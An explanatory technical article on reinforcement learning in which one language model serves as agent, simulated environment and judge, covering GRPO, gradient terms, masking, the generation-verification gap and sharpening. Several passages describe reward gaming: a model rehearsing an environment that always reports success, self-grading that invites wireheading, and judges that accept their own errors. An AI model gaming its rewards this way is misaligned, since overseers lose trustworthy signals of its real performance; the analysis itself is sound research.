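# Reinforcement learning in which one language model is both agent and environment

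## How one model can be both agent and environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The system that acts is the agent, and whatever responds to it is the environment, such as a chess opponent, a web browser, or a customer on the phone. Since 2022, developers have used reinforcement learning at scale to train large language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The language model is usually the agent, and the environment is something else, such as a database, a program that checks answers, or a person.

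A language model can also write an environment's responses. For example, it can write confirmations when instructed to act as a booking system, or set questions and mark answers when instructed to act as an examiner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general case, in which language models choose the agent's actions, determine how the environment changes, and provide the reward. One model can fill all three roles if a program calls it repeatedly with different instructions. The most familiar loop of this kind is self-reflection, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it.

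Such loops are attractive because real environments take a lot of engineering and human grading takes time. But the model then learns from text and scores produced by the same network the training is supposed to improve, so for each loop one has to ask where new information enters, if at all.

### The parts of a decision process

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday afternoon, and the assistant can call a calendar program. The state $s_t$ is the whole situation at step $t$, including every entry in the calendar. An action $a_t$ is what the model writes next, such as a call that lists Thursday's entries. The program returns an observation $o_t$, such as a line of text showing a meeting from two to three. A call that moves the appointment changes the calendar, and the transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each new state.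 The reward is 1 if the appointment ends up on Thursday afternoon with every other entry intact, and 0 otherwise.

The model's input is the history $h_t$, which consists of the request and all the actions and observations so far. It has no direct access to the calendar's contents. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns this history into a probability for each possible action. In this example, the policy is the language model under its acting prompt. A rollout is one complete run, from request to final answer.

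Because the agent works from observations instead of the state, this arrangement is formally a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it with seven parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the transition function, the reward function, the possible observations, an observation function that gives the probability of each observation, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

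Now take the calendar program away and let the same model write its replies. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, a method that trains tool-using agents in this way, express the swap with two role prompts:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, \text{ACT}), \qquad \hat{o}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t, \text{REHEARSE}).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It appears in both expressions, so the two roles share their weights. The hat on $\hat{o}_t$ marks a rehearsed response, one that the acting model wrote itself.

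A real calendar has entries for Thursday whether or not the agent checks them. When the model simulates the calendar, no stored entries exist, and the reply depends only on the transcript and the weights. The transcript is therefore the whole state, and the process is partially observable in name only. If the program running the loop deleted the exchange and asked for Thursday's entries again, the model might well return different meetings.

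When one model is both agent and environment, separate prompts can still give one role information that the other lacks. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both sides of a word game. The attacker's prompt contains a secret word, and the attacker tries to make the defender say it. The defender tries to identify the word first. Each player is the other's environment, and the two share the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

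In a much weaker sense, every language model is its own environment. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. All the randomness in the process comes from the policy. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, describes the model on this account as "world simulator and agent" at the same time.

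That is true whenever a model generates text, whether it is adding figures or writing a limerick, so it doesn't distinguish the loops of interest. In those loops, the model changes role. Given a second prompt, the same weights produce text or a number that either shapes the agent's next action or sets its reward. Appending a token is also a fixed operation with nothing to learn, whereas the replies of a calendar the model simulates change when $\theta$ changes.

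One can treat the calendar's tokens either as more actions of a single large policy or as observations from an environment that shares the policy's weights. The choice makes no practical difference until training starts, when it determines which tokens receive a gradient.

### Self-reflection as a decision process

For example, a model might be given a writing prompt that asks for the price of twelve pens at £2 for three, and draft the answer "£6". A program then gives the same weights the question and the draft, with an instruction to look for mistakes, and the model writes that twelve pens make four sets of three. A third call, which includes the question, draft and critique, produces "£8".

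With $y_k$ for the $k$-th draft, $c_k$ for the critique of it and $s_k$ for the transcript so far, the loop is

$$y_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_k, \text{WRITE}), \qquad c_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_k, y_k, \text{CRITICISE}), \qquad s_{k+1} = s_k \oplus (y_k, c_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means "add to the end". The transcript is the state, the draft is the action and the critique is the observation. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or when a critique finds no fault. If there is a reward, it usually falls on the last draft.

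None of these steps adds information from outside. The model samples its critique from a distribution that its weights and the transcript already determine. This extra computation may still be useful, since a model can sometimes recognise an error that it did not avoid. However, a mistaken critique is added to the transcript just as a sound one is.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the roles differently in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They study models that check their work within one long answer, without a separate critic's prompt. The state is the question together with the current candidate answer and its reasoning. A sampling policy $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ writes a candidate, and a decision policy $\pi_d$ then chooses between STOP and RESAMPLE. The reward is 1 if the final candidate matches the known correct answer, so the answer key provides outside information.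 They separate the two policies for analysis, but a single network produces every token. To locate decisions in real transcripts, they search for phrases such as "Let me recompute".

The gradient of a rollout's log-probability then splits into a sum over sampling steps and a sum over decisions, and the reward multiplies both by the same number. Zhao and colleagues call this balanced attribution and say it is why reinforcement learning can teach a model when to revise. They contrast it with the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is summed over tokens and so affects a reasoning trace of several hundred tokens far more than a single decision. The balance is only partial, because the gradient for a sampling step is also a sum over those hundreds of tokens, and multiplying it by the same reward does not make its effect equal to that of a decision.

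Zhao and colleagues treat the self-check as an action, and training optimizes it directly. In the draft-and-critique loop, it is an observation, and the trainer can choose whether it contributes to the update.

### Changing the context and changing the weights

Reflexion and Self-Refine, two prompting methods from 2023, leave the model's parameters $\theta$ unchanged. A second draft differs from the first because the model reads a longer transcript, and deleting the transcript removes its effect on later answers. The loop can still be described in terms of states and observations, but no reward updates the network.

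A training loop collects rewards from many rollouts and changes $\theta$ so that well-rewarded text becomes more probable. This change persists after the transcript ends. When the roles share weights, it affects all of them, so an update meant to improve the writer also changes the critic.

The algorithm behind much of this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its predecessor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. In the form that Li and colleagues give, rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

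$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take four rollouts of the dentist task, of which only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the tokens of the first rollout more probable and those of the other three less so. To keep each step small, GRPO computes the ratio $w$ of a token's new probability to its old one and maximises

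$$\min\big(w\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big).$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token in the successful rollout contributes no further gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference model.

Two consequences of the formula matter when the model supplies its own rewards. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Dividing by $\sigma$ also discards the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose the model grades its own four answers 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The advantages are 1.73 and $-0.58$, the same as for one success and three failures. A slight and possibly accidental difference in the model's grades therefore changes the weights as much as a verified success does.

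### Four jobs, and where the reward comes from

Apart from acting, a model can do four jobs for itself, each of which replaces a different part of the decision process.

- It can respond, writing what a tool, a website or a user would send back. This replaces the transition and observation functions.
- It can set tasks, writing the problem with which a rollout begins. This replaces the distribution of starting states.
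- It can criticise a draft in words. The critique is an observation, and the next draft depends on it.
- It can score a result with a number or a preference. This replaces the reward function, and the acting role need never read the score.

A bad critique from the model spoils one rollout, though in training the reward may still penalize the bad result. But when the model gives a bad score, training uses that score directly to update the weights.

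Few systems give the model all four jobs. Xu and colleagues let the policy write the tool responses but take the reward from an answer checker or a separate, larger judge model. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) do the reverse in what they call a self-grading process. The tasks come from existing datasets, the action is an answer $y$ paired with a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $g$ itself. They distinguish this implemented reward from the intended reward, the true quality of the answer.

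Yang and colleagues sort rewards by mechanism, into learned reward models, rules, and language models acting as judges. When a model is its own environment, sorting rewards by where their information comes from is more useful, because a judge may be the policy itself or an unrelated model.

| Source of the reward | How the number arises | What comes from outside the model | Shifts when the policy's weights shift? |
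|---|---|---|---|
| Internal statistic | A program measures a property of the network's own response to its text, such as confidence | Nothing | Yes |
| Self-grade | The same weights write a score under a judging prompt | Nothing except the wording of the prompt | Yes |
| Majority vote | A program rewards the answer most common among the model's own samples | Nothing | Yes |
| Frozen earlier copy | An older version of the same model writes the score | Nothing new | No, until someone replaces the copy |
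| Separate judge model | A different model scores the result, often against a checklist | The other model's training, and the checklist | No |
| Learned reward model | A network predicts which answer annotators would prefer | Past preferences of people or other models | No |
| Reference answer | A program compares the result with an answer key | The answer key | No |
| Code execution or proof checking | An interpreter runs tests, or a checker inspects each step | The behaviour of the code, or the rules of the logic | No |
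| Real outcome | Someone inspects the real calendar, or asks the real user | The state of the world | No |

Only the last three rows are strictly external checks, meaning signals that the model cannot set by writing text. A separate judge brings in outside information, but persuasive wording can still sway it. External checks also have limits. For example, if the model wrote the tests, running them shows whether the code passes them, but not whether they fit the task.

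### The gradient when the environment shares the weights

To improve a policy, a trainer needs the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction in which to move $\theta$. Let $q_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ be the probability of an observation when the model itself writes it under the environment prompt, and let $d(x)$ be the probability of task $x$. A rollout $\tau$ then has the probability

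$$p_\theta(\tau) = d(x) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; q_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ may depend on the weights too, as a self-grade does. Expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R_\theta(\tau)$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla p_\theta(\tau) + \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla R_\theta(\tau).$$

Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, the first sum is an average over rollouts, which a trainer can estimate by sampling. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the factor $d(x)$ drops out because it does not contain $\theta$. The result has three parts:

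$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R_\theta \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[R_\theta \sum_t \nabla \log q_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R_\theta\big].$$

The first term makes actions in high-reward rollouts more probable, and the second does the same for environment tokens. The third changes the reward function so that it gives the same rollouts higher reward. If the model also sets the tasks, $d$ depends on $\theta$ too, and a similar expression for the task tokens is added to the second term.

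The same mathematics applies outside language models. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, gave the general gradient rule for a parameter that affects both the sampling distribution and the quantity being averaged. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the same three kinds of term for environments that react to the policy in use. Their example is a bank whose approval rate changes the credit scores of later applicants. As printed, their theorem weights the transition term by an advantage that depends only on the current state and action, which makes the term average to zero. The estimator in their algorithm correctly uses the return that actually followed.

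As a toy example, suppose the model has a single parameter $\theta$, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The acting role requests the right booking with probability $p$, and the environment role then reports success with probability $p$. If both happen, the reward is the probability that the judging role assigns to "well done", which is also $p$; otherwise it is 0. The expected reward is therefore $p^3$. At $\theta = 0$, it equals 0.125 and its gradient is 0.1875. Each of the three roles contributes 0.0625 to that gradient, so only a third of the incentive is to act better.

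When the grade is sampled text instead of a probability, it behaves like an action, and the third term becomes $g\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(g \mid \cdot)$, which raises the probability of high grades. Africa and Ting train this way, combining the log-probabilities of the answer and the grade in a single update.

### Which terms practical methods drop

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the first term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the transition model strongly affects which rollouts occur, but its gradient is zero because it does not contain the policy's parameters. The agent can therefore learn from samples without knowing how the world produces them.

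Language-model training has to separate actions from observations explicitly, because both sit in one stream of tokens and a program would otherwise train on all of them. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, removes the observation tokens from the training objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states the rule as "never train on tokens the model didn't write". *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model to query databases. It lets the model see the returned rows in later steps but excludes them from the objective, so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce the contents of particular databases. *Selective Rollout* (2026) says that training without the mask is unstable, with sudden jumps in gradient size when the environment produces unexpected text.

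These reasons assume that the tokens came from outside the model. When the same weights wrote the calendar's reply, the second term is part of the gradient, and masking it out is a choice. A good argument for masking is that, whenever the reward depends on what the transcript shows, the second term pushes the model towards rehearsing a calendar that always reports a free Thursday, which makes every booking succeed. Xu and colleagues nonetheless keep this term and train both roles on task success, with a separate average reward as the baseline for each role.

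*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trains on observations in a different way. It removes the mask during supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model imitates recorded expert rollouts, so the model also learns to predict what a real terminal printed. This makes an 8-billion-parameter model somewhat less reliable on single attempts, but with sixteen attempts per task it solves 24 tasks instead of 21. The training target is the true observation, whether or not success followed, whereas the second term of the gradient has no such target and makes whatever reply went with reward more likely.

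The same choice arises in methods that feed a model its own earlier output. *iGRPO* (2026), which trains on self-feedback, holds the augmented prompt fixed when taking the gradient, so the update improves the answer given that prompt but doesn't account for how $\theta$ affected the prompt.

A stop-gradient usually removes the third term by making the training software treat a quantity as a constant. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) gives higher rewards to answers that would produce smaller gradients in the current network. It ranks the answers in a group and spaces the rewards evenly, so four answers receive $-1$, $-1/3$, $1/3$ and $1$. The ranking depends on the weights, but the method treats the rewards as constants during the update, which avoids the extra computation of differentiating through a gradient.

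*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the third term. It trains language models to give numerical scores, using a reward that depends on the model's expected score $\hat{y}_\theta$, the average of the digits weighted by the probability of each. If the model puts half its probability on 2 and half on 4, the expected score is 3. Against a reference score of 5, the main part of the reward is $-(3-5)^2 = -4$. The first term trains the reasoning that precedes the score, and the third corrects the score directly. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Pearson correlation with the reference scores was 8.4 points higher than with supervised fine-tuning. Keeping the third term is safe here because it pulls the model's score towards an outside reference. If the reward were only the model's own grade, the same term would just push that grade up.

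### Why the environment moves anyway

A mask removes environment tokens from the objective. It does not remove the environment role from the network. Suppose one update follows only the gradient of an action token, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \hat{A}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

The log-probability of some environment reply $o$, in any context $h'$ and after any action $a'$, then changes by approximately

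$$\eta\, \hat{A}\;\, \nabla \log q_\theta(o \mid h', a') \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. Training does not force them to be, and they will normally overlap because both roles use the same layers to write about the same calendar.

In the toy case, if an update based on the action term alone raises $\theta$ from 0 to 1, $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.73. With a separate, fixed environment and judge, expected reward would rise from 0.125 to 0.183. With shared weights, it rises to 0.391. Better acting accounts for a little over a fifth of that gain. The rest comes from the environment reporting success more often and the judge scoring more generously, although neither role received any gradient. Real networks have billions of weights and the roles overlap only partly, so this side effect may be small, or it may make the environment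 harsher instead.

GRPO's comparisons within a group remain valid even though training changes the environment, because all four rollouts use the same weights. Comparisons over time are less reliable, since a rising average reward can reflect a better agent, an easier environment or a more lenient judge, and only a test outside the loop can distinguish these. A subtler problem arises when a trainer takes several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. The ratio $w$ corrects for the change in action probabilities since sampling. With an external environment, no other correction is necessary, because the environment's probabilities stay the same and cancel out. With shared weights, those probabilities change too, so they don't cancel, and a masked objective ignores the mismatch.

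One remedy is to give the environment role a frozen copy of the weights, which makes the second term zero and the mask exact. However, the copy takes up memory, and the environment changes abruptly whenever the trainer refreshes the copy. Wang and colleagues instead try to anticipate how the environment will change. Their method adds a correction to each player's update. The correction's two factors are how the player's change will alter the opponent's next update and how sensitive the player's return is to the opponent's behaviour. An exact calculation would need second derivatives across the whole network, so they use a truncated approximation.

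Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that react to the policy, and it distinguishes two possible outcomes of training. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it has brought about, while a performatively optimal policy has the highest return once its effect on the environment is counted. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) showed that repeatedly optimising a regularised objective, treating the current environment as given in each round, converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions about the dynamics. A stable policy can still perform poorly. In a small grid world, Basu and colleagues' method, which uses all three terms, reached an average return of about 18, while a method that aims for stability stayed near 0.

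For the bank, this is a reason to keep the extra terms, because its applicants' credit really does change. A rehearsed calendar, however, is imagined by the model. If the model also generates the reward, the performatively optimal policy may be one that always imagines a free calendar and gives itself a high reward. A method that finds this policy has optimised the wrong thing. The convergence proofs also assume that the environment responds smoothly and within known bounds to each change of policy, and no one has established this for a language model that writes its own observations.

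## Formal arguments about what a model can learn from its own judgement

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, has a language model revise its own answers to comply with a short list of written rules, and then trains the model on the revisions. People write the rules, but nobody supplies better answers. By 2023 this had raised a general puzzle about self-reflection, which is how a model can improve by learning from its own revisions.

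### The information argument

Let $W$ stand for the facts that decide which answers are right, $\theta_0$ for the model's weights before training, and $D$ for everything the loop generates, including drafts, critiques and scores. If a program computes $D$ from $\theta_0$ and random numbers alone, then

$$I(W; D) \le I(W; \theta_0).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The rule is called the data processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states it for any processing, random or not. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ordinary training on human preferences. Turning the preferences into a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, and neither can sampling more text from the policy.

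The argument requires a closed loop, in which $D$ depends only on the weights and chance. The loop is no longer closed if the model runs one program, opens one web page or sees one answer key. Questions that people write can also add information, since "Why did the bridge collapse in 1940?" reveals that a bridge collapsed. The inequality limits information rather than accuracy, and a model may answer much less accurately than it could with the same weights and more time.

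### The reply from computation

The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, 89 and 97, so telling someone the factors adds no information in the sense of the inequality. But finding them takes a series of trial divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. A model that multiplies reliably but guesses factors badly could propose many pairs, keep those that pass the check, and train on them. It might then find factors faster. The training would add no information about arithmetic, but it would store the results of a long computation in the weights.

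Finzi and colleagues put this formally by measuring information for an observer with limited computing time. One of their theorems concerns a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches $k$ random bits into $n$ bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones. To a fast observer, the entropy, or unpredictability, rises by more than

$$n - k - n\,\varepsilon(k) - c,$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ is the small advantage that a fast algorithm may have and $c$ is a constant. An observer with unlimited time would see no increase.

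Those extra bits are noise, so the theorem alone does not help a learner. Finzi and colleagues define a second quantity, epiplexity, for the structure that a bounded observer can extract. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple updating rule. The models learned the pattern almost at once under one rule, made no progress under another, and improved slowly under a third as they picked up more structure. The three rules were about equally simple and took the same computation to run, so computation can create structure worth learning but often does not.

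Their best-known example is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without human games. But the rules of chess determine who has won, and AlphaZero cannot change them, so the result of each game is an external check. A model that grades its own essay has no such check. AlphaZero's success with an exact judge therefore leaves open what computation can achieve with a fallible one.

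It also matters whether a particular network checks answers better than it writes them. In complexity theory, some problems are easier to check than to solve, but this is a fact about the best possible algorithms. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that the two skills can also differ within one network. A reward model that computes its score from a language model's own probabilities can learn to rank right answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

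Swamy and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, and training optimises both perfectly, then training a policy against a learned reward model produces the same policy as fitting it directly to the preferences. In practice, using a reward model works better. The explanation they find best supported is that a simple reward model is easier to learn from the data, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. However, their preferences come from outside the model, whereas a model that judges itself has to rely on whatever checking skill it gained in earlier training.

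### Defining the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into something one can measure. Let $f$ be the author, $g$ the judge, $u(x,y)$ the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $J(f)$ the author's average quality. The judge scores each answer, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. A simple filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Reweighting the author's answers gives a new distribution, and the gap is the resulting change in average quality:

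$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(x,y), \qquad \text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

For a single question, a line of algebra shows what the gap depends on:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The judge helps exactly when the weights it gives the author's answers to that question correlate positively with their true quality. If the answers are all of equal quality, the covariance is zero and even a perfect judge adds nothing. Training must also transfer any gain from filtering to the model's parameters. If the retrained model falls short of the filtered answers by at most $\varepsilon$, it improves by at least that gain minus $\varepsilon$.

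Suppose an author is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones. The benefit then depends on how many of the 40 wrong ones it also accepts.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Gain over the author alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 54 of 66, or 82% | 22 points |
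| 80% | 32 | 54 of 86, or 63% | 3 points |
| 90% | 36 | 54 of 90, or 60% | None |

Above 90%, filtering with the judge lowers the share of right answers. Filtering multiplies the author's 60:40 odds of being right by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. A judge that accepts nearly everything therefore barely changes the odds, even if it almost never rejects a right answer.

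The table describes the accepted answers as a group. Suppose the author always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. The answers passed by the judge in the top row would still be 82% right, but only because the judge dropped questions the author cannot answer. Sampling again would produce the same mistakes, so the gap as Song and colleagues define it would be zero.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use the group calculation, which they call verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the author's accuracy. They tested it on 144 pairings of author and judge, with the author trying again until the judge accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three, so the answers evidently varied enough for resampling to help.

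### What the measurements show

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have had no training beyond pretraining on text. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. One judging method used the probability of the word "Correct", another had the model reason before giving a score or verdict, and a third compared answers in a knockout tournament.

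On mathematics problems, with reasoned scores, the relative gap (the gain divided by the room left for improvement) rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Small models such as Llama-2 7B had gaps of zero or below with nearly every method. However, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 3.4 points when judged by the probability of "Correct", compared with 2.4 for the 72-billion-parameter version. With reasoned verdicts, the smaller model gained only 0.2 points. A near-zero gap may therefore reflect the judging prompt as much as the model.

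Tasks whose answers are easy to check in theory did not always show a gap either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points, while smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. On trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point at every size, perhaps because recognising an answer draws on the same knowledge as recalling it.

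When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right declined, so the model had lost some rare correct answers. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model the whole process as driven by the gap. They estimate the limit of the process by fitting curves to training runs and cannot derive it in advance.

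A more recent test also suggests that a model needs some initial competence. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on logic puzzles, using preferences from the model's own checks. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose by 31.2% relative to its starting accuracy. The paper puts the threshold at about 30% initial accuracy, but this is a rough estimate because it comes from comparing a few model sizes on one kind of puzzle.

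But greater ability does not keep widening the gap. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from judging their own answers, and that more accurate models gained no more from it than less accurate ones. Training for reasoning made Qwen models better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This seems to contradict the earlier trend with pretraining compute, but that trend came from older base models, whereas newer reasoning models often check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate check therefore adds little, which is plausible, although counting phrases does not show that the checks worked.

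Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them after each pass through the data. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to recognise it longer when they later trained on other material. After an update replaced a fact, they produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one, so a judge in that state would approve outdated answers.

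Davidson and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own wrong scores, keeping only the scores it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement, and the model may find it easier to reject an altered score from someone else than one it has just produced. A filter also cannot select the right score unless the model produces it in one of its attempts. Both points help to explain how a model can be better at recognising facts than recalling them while the gap that Song and colleagues measured on trivia stays near zero.

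### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, gave the reply from computation its most precise form. They call it sharpening: training shifts probability towards answers that the model itself scores highly. For their theorems, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer under the original model:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

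Let $y^*(x)$ be the answer with the highest score. Finding it can be extremely hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model counts as sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. The learner may draw answers from the original model and see their probabilities, and it is more efficient the fewer draws it needs.

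That cost depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the original model already gives to its top answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the top answer has probability 1/50 on every question, the coefficient is 50, and the learner needs about 50 draws to see that answer once.

The simpler of their two methods draws many answers per question, keeps the most probable, and fine-tunes the model on those. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it needs about

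$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

draws, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the learner could end up with. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a fixed $\delta$, no method that draws the same number of answers for every question can do much better in the worst case. Fine-tuning is therefore close to optimal, but becomes very expensive when the model rarely writes its own top answer.

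Their other method uses reinforcement learning. It maximises the self-reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, and the ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, training squares and rescales them, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With $\beta = 0.25$, the top answer rises to about 0.92 and the second falls to about 0.07. The ranking never changes, even if the second answer is the right one.

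If the method learns only from answers drawn from the original model, it still needs good coverage. If it explores, with a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers, a measure of how hard the class of models is to explore replaces the coverage coefficient in the bound. For a simple class in which probabilities depend on $d$ known features, the number of draws needed grows polynomially with $d$, while fine-tuning can need a number exponential in $d$. This guarantee also requires a clear margin between the top answer and the runner-up, and nobody has shown that large neural networks are as easy to explore as this simple class.

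Exploration here means searching for answers that the original model rates highly, and it adds no outside facts. The theorems also assume that the class of models contains the sharpened one and that the score stays fixed. The second assumption fails when the model being trained grades its own answers, because its scores change as its weights do.

Most importantly, the theorems show how to reach the most probable answer but not whether that answer is right, which has to be tested by experiment. Huang and colleagues did this by drawing up to 50 answers per question and choosing the most probable. This beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task, but did not always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Choosing by total probability sometimes favoured short answers that skipped useful reasoning. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised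 the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini on competition mathematics by 19% relative to greedy decoding, but by only 2% on easier word problems. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

### Shared weights and shared errors

A model cannot tell from its own verdicts which row of the earlier table describes it. Suppose it accepts 86 of its 100 answers. This happens in the middle row, where only 54 of the 86 are right, but it would also happen if the author were right 86 times and the judge were perfect. Asking the judge how confident it is does not distinguish the two cases, because the reply comes from the same weights, and we would already need to know that its confidence is higher when its verdicts are right. Contradictory verdicts can show that a judge is unreliable, but an unreliable judge can also give consistent verdicts.

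A judge that shares the author's weights is more likely to accept the author's mistakes. If the author gives the wrong capital of a country because the weights associate that city with the country, the judge has the same association. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with six fairly small open models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

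Jin and colleagues separated judges' bias towards their own errors from general leniency by adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's wrong answers were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own, and at 90% the judge in the worked example adds nothing.

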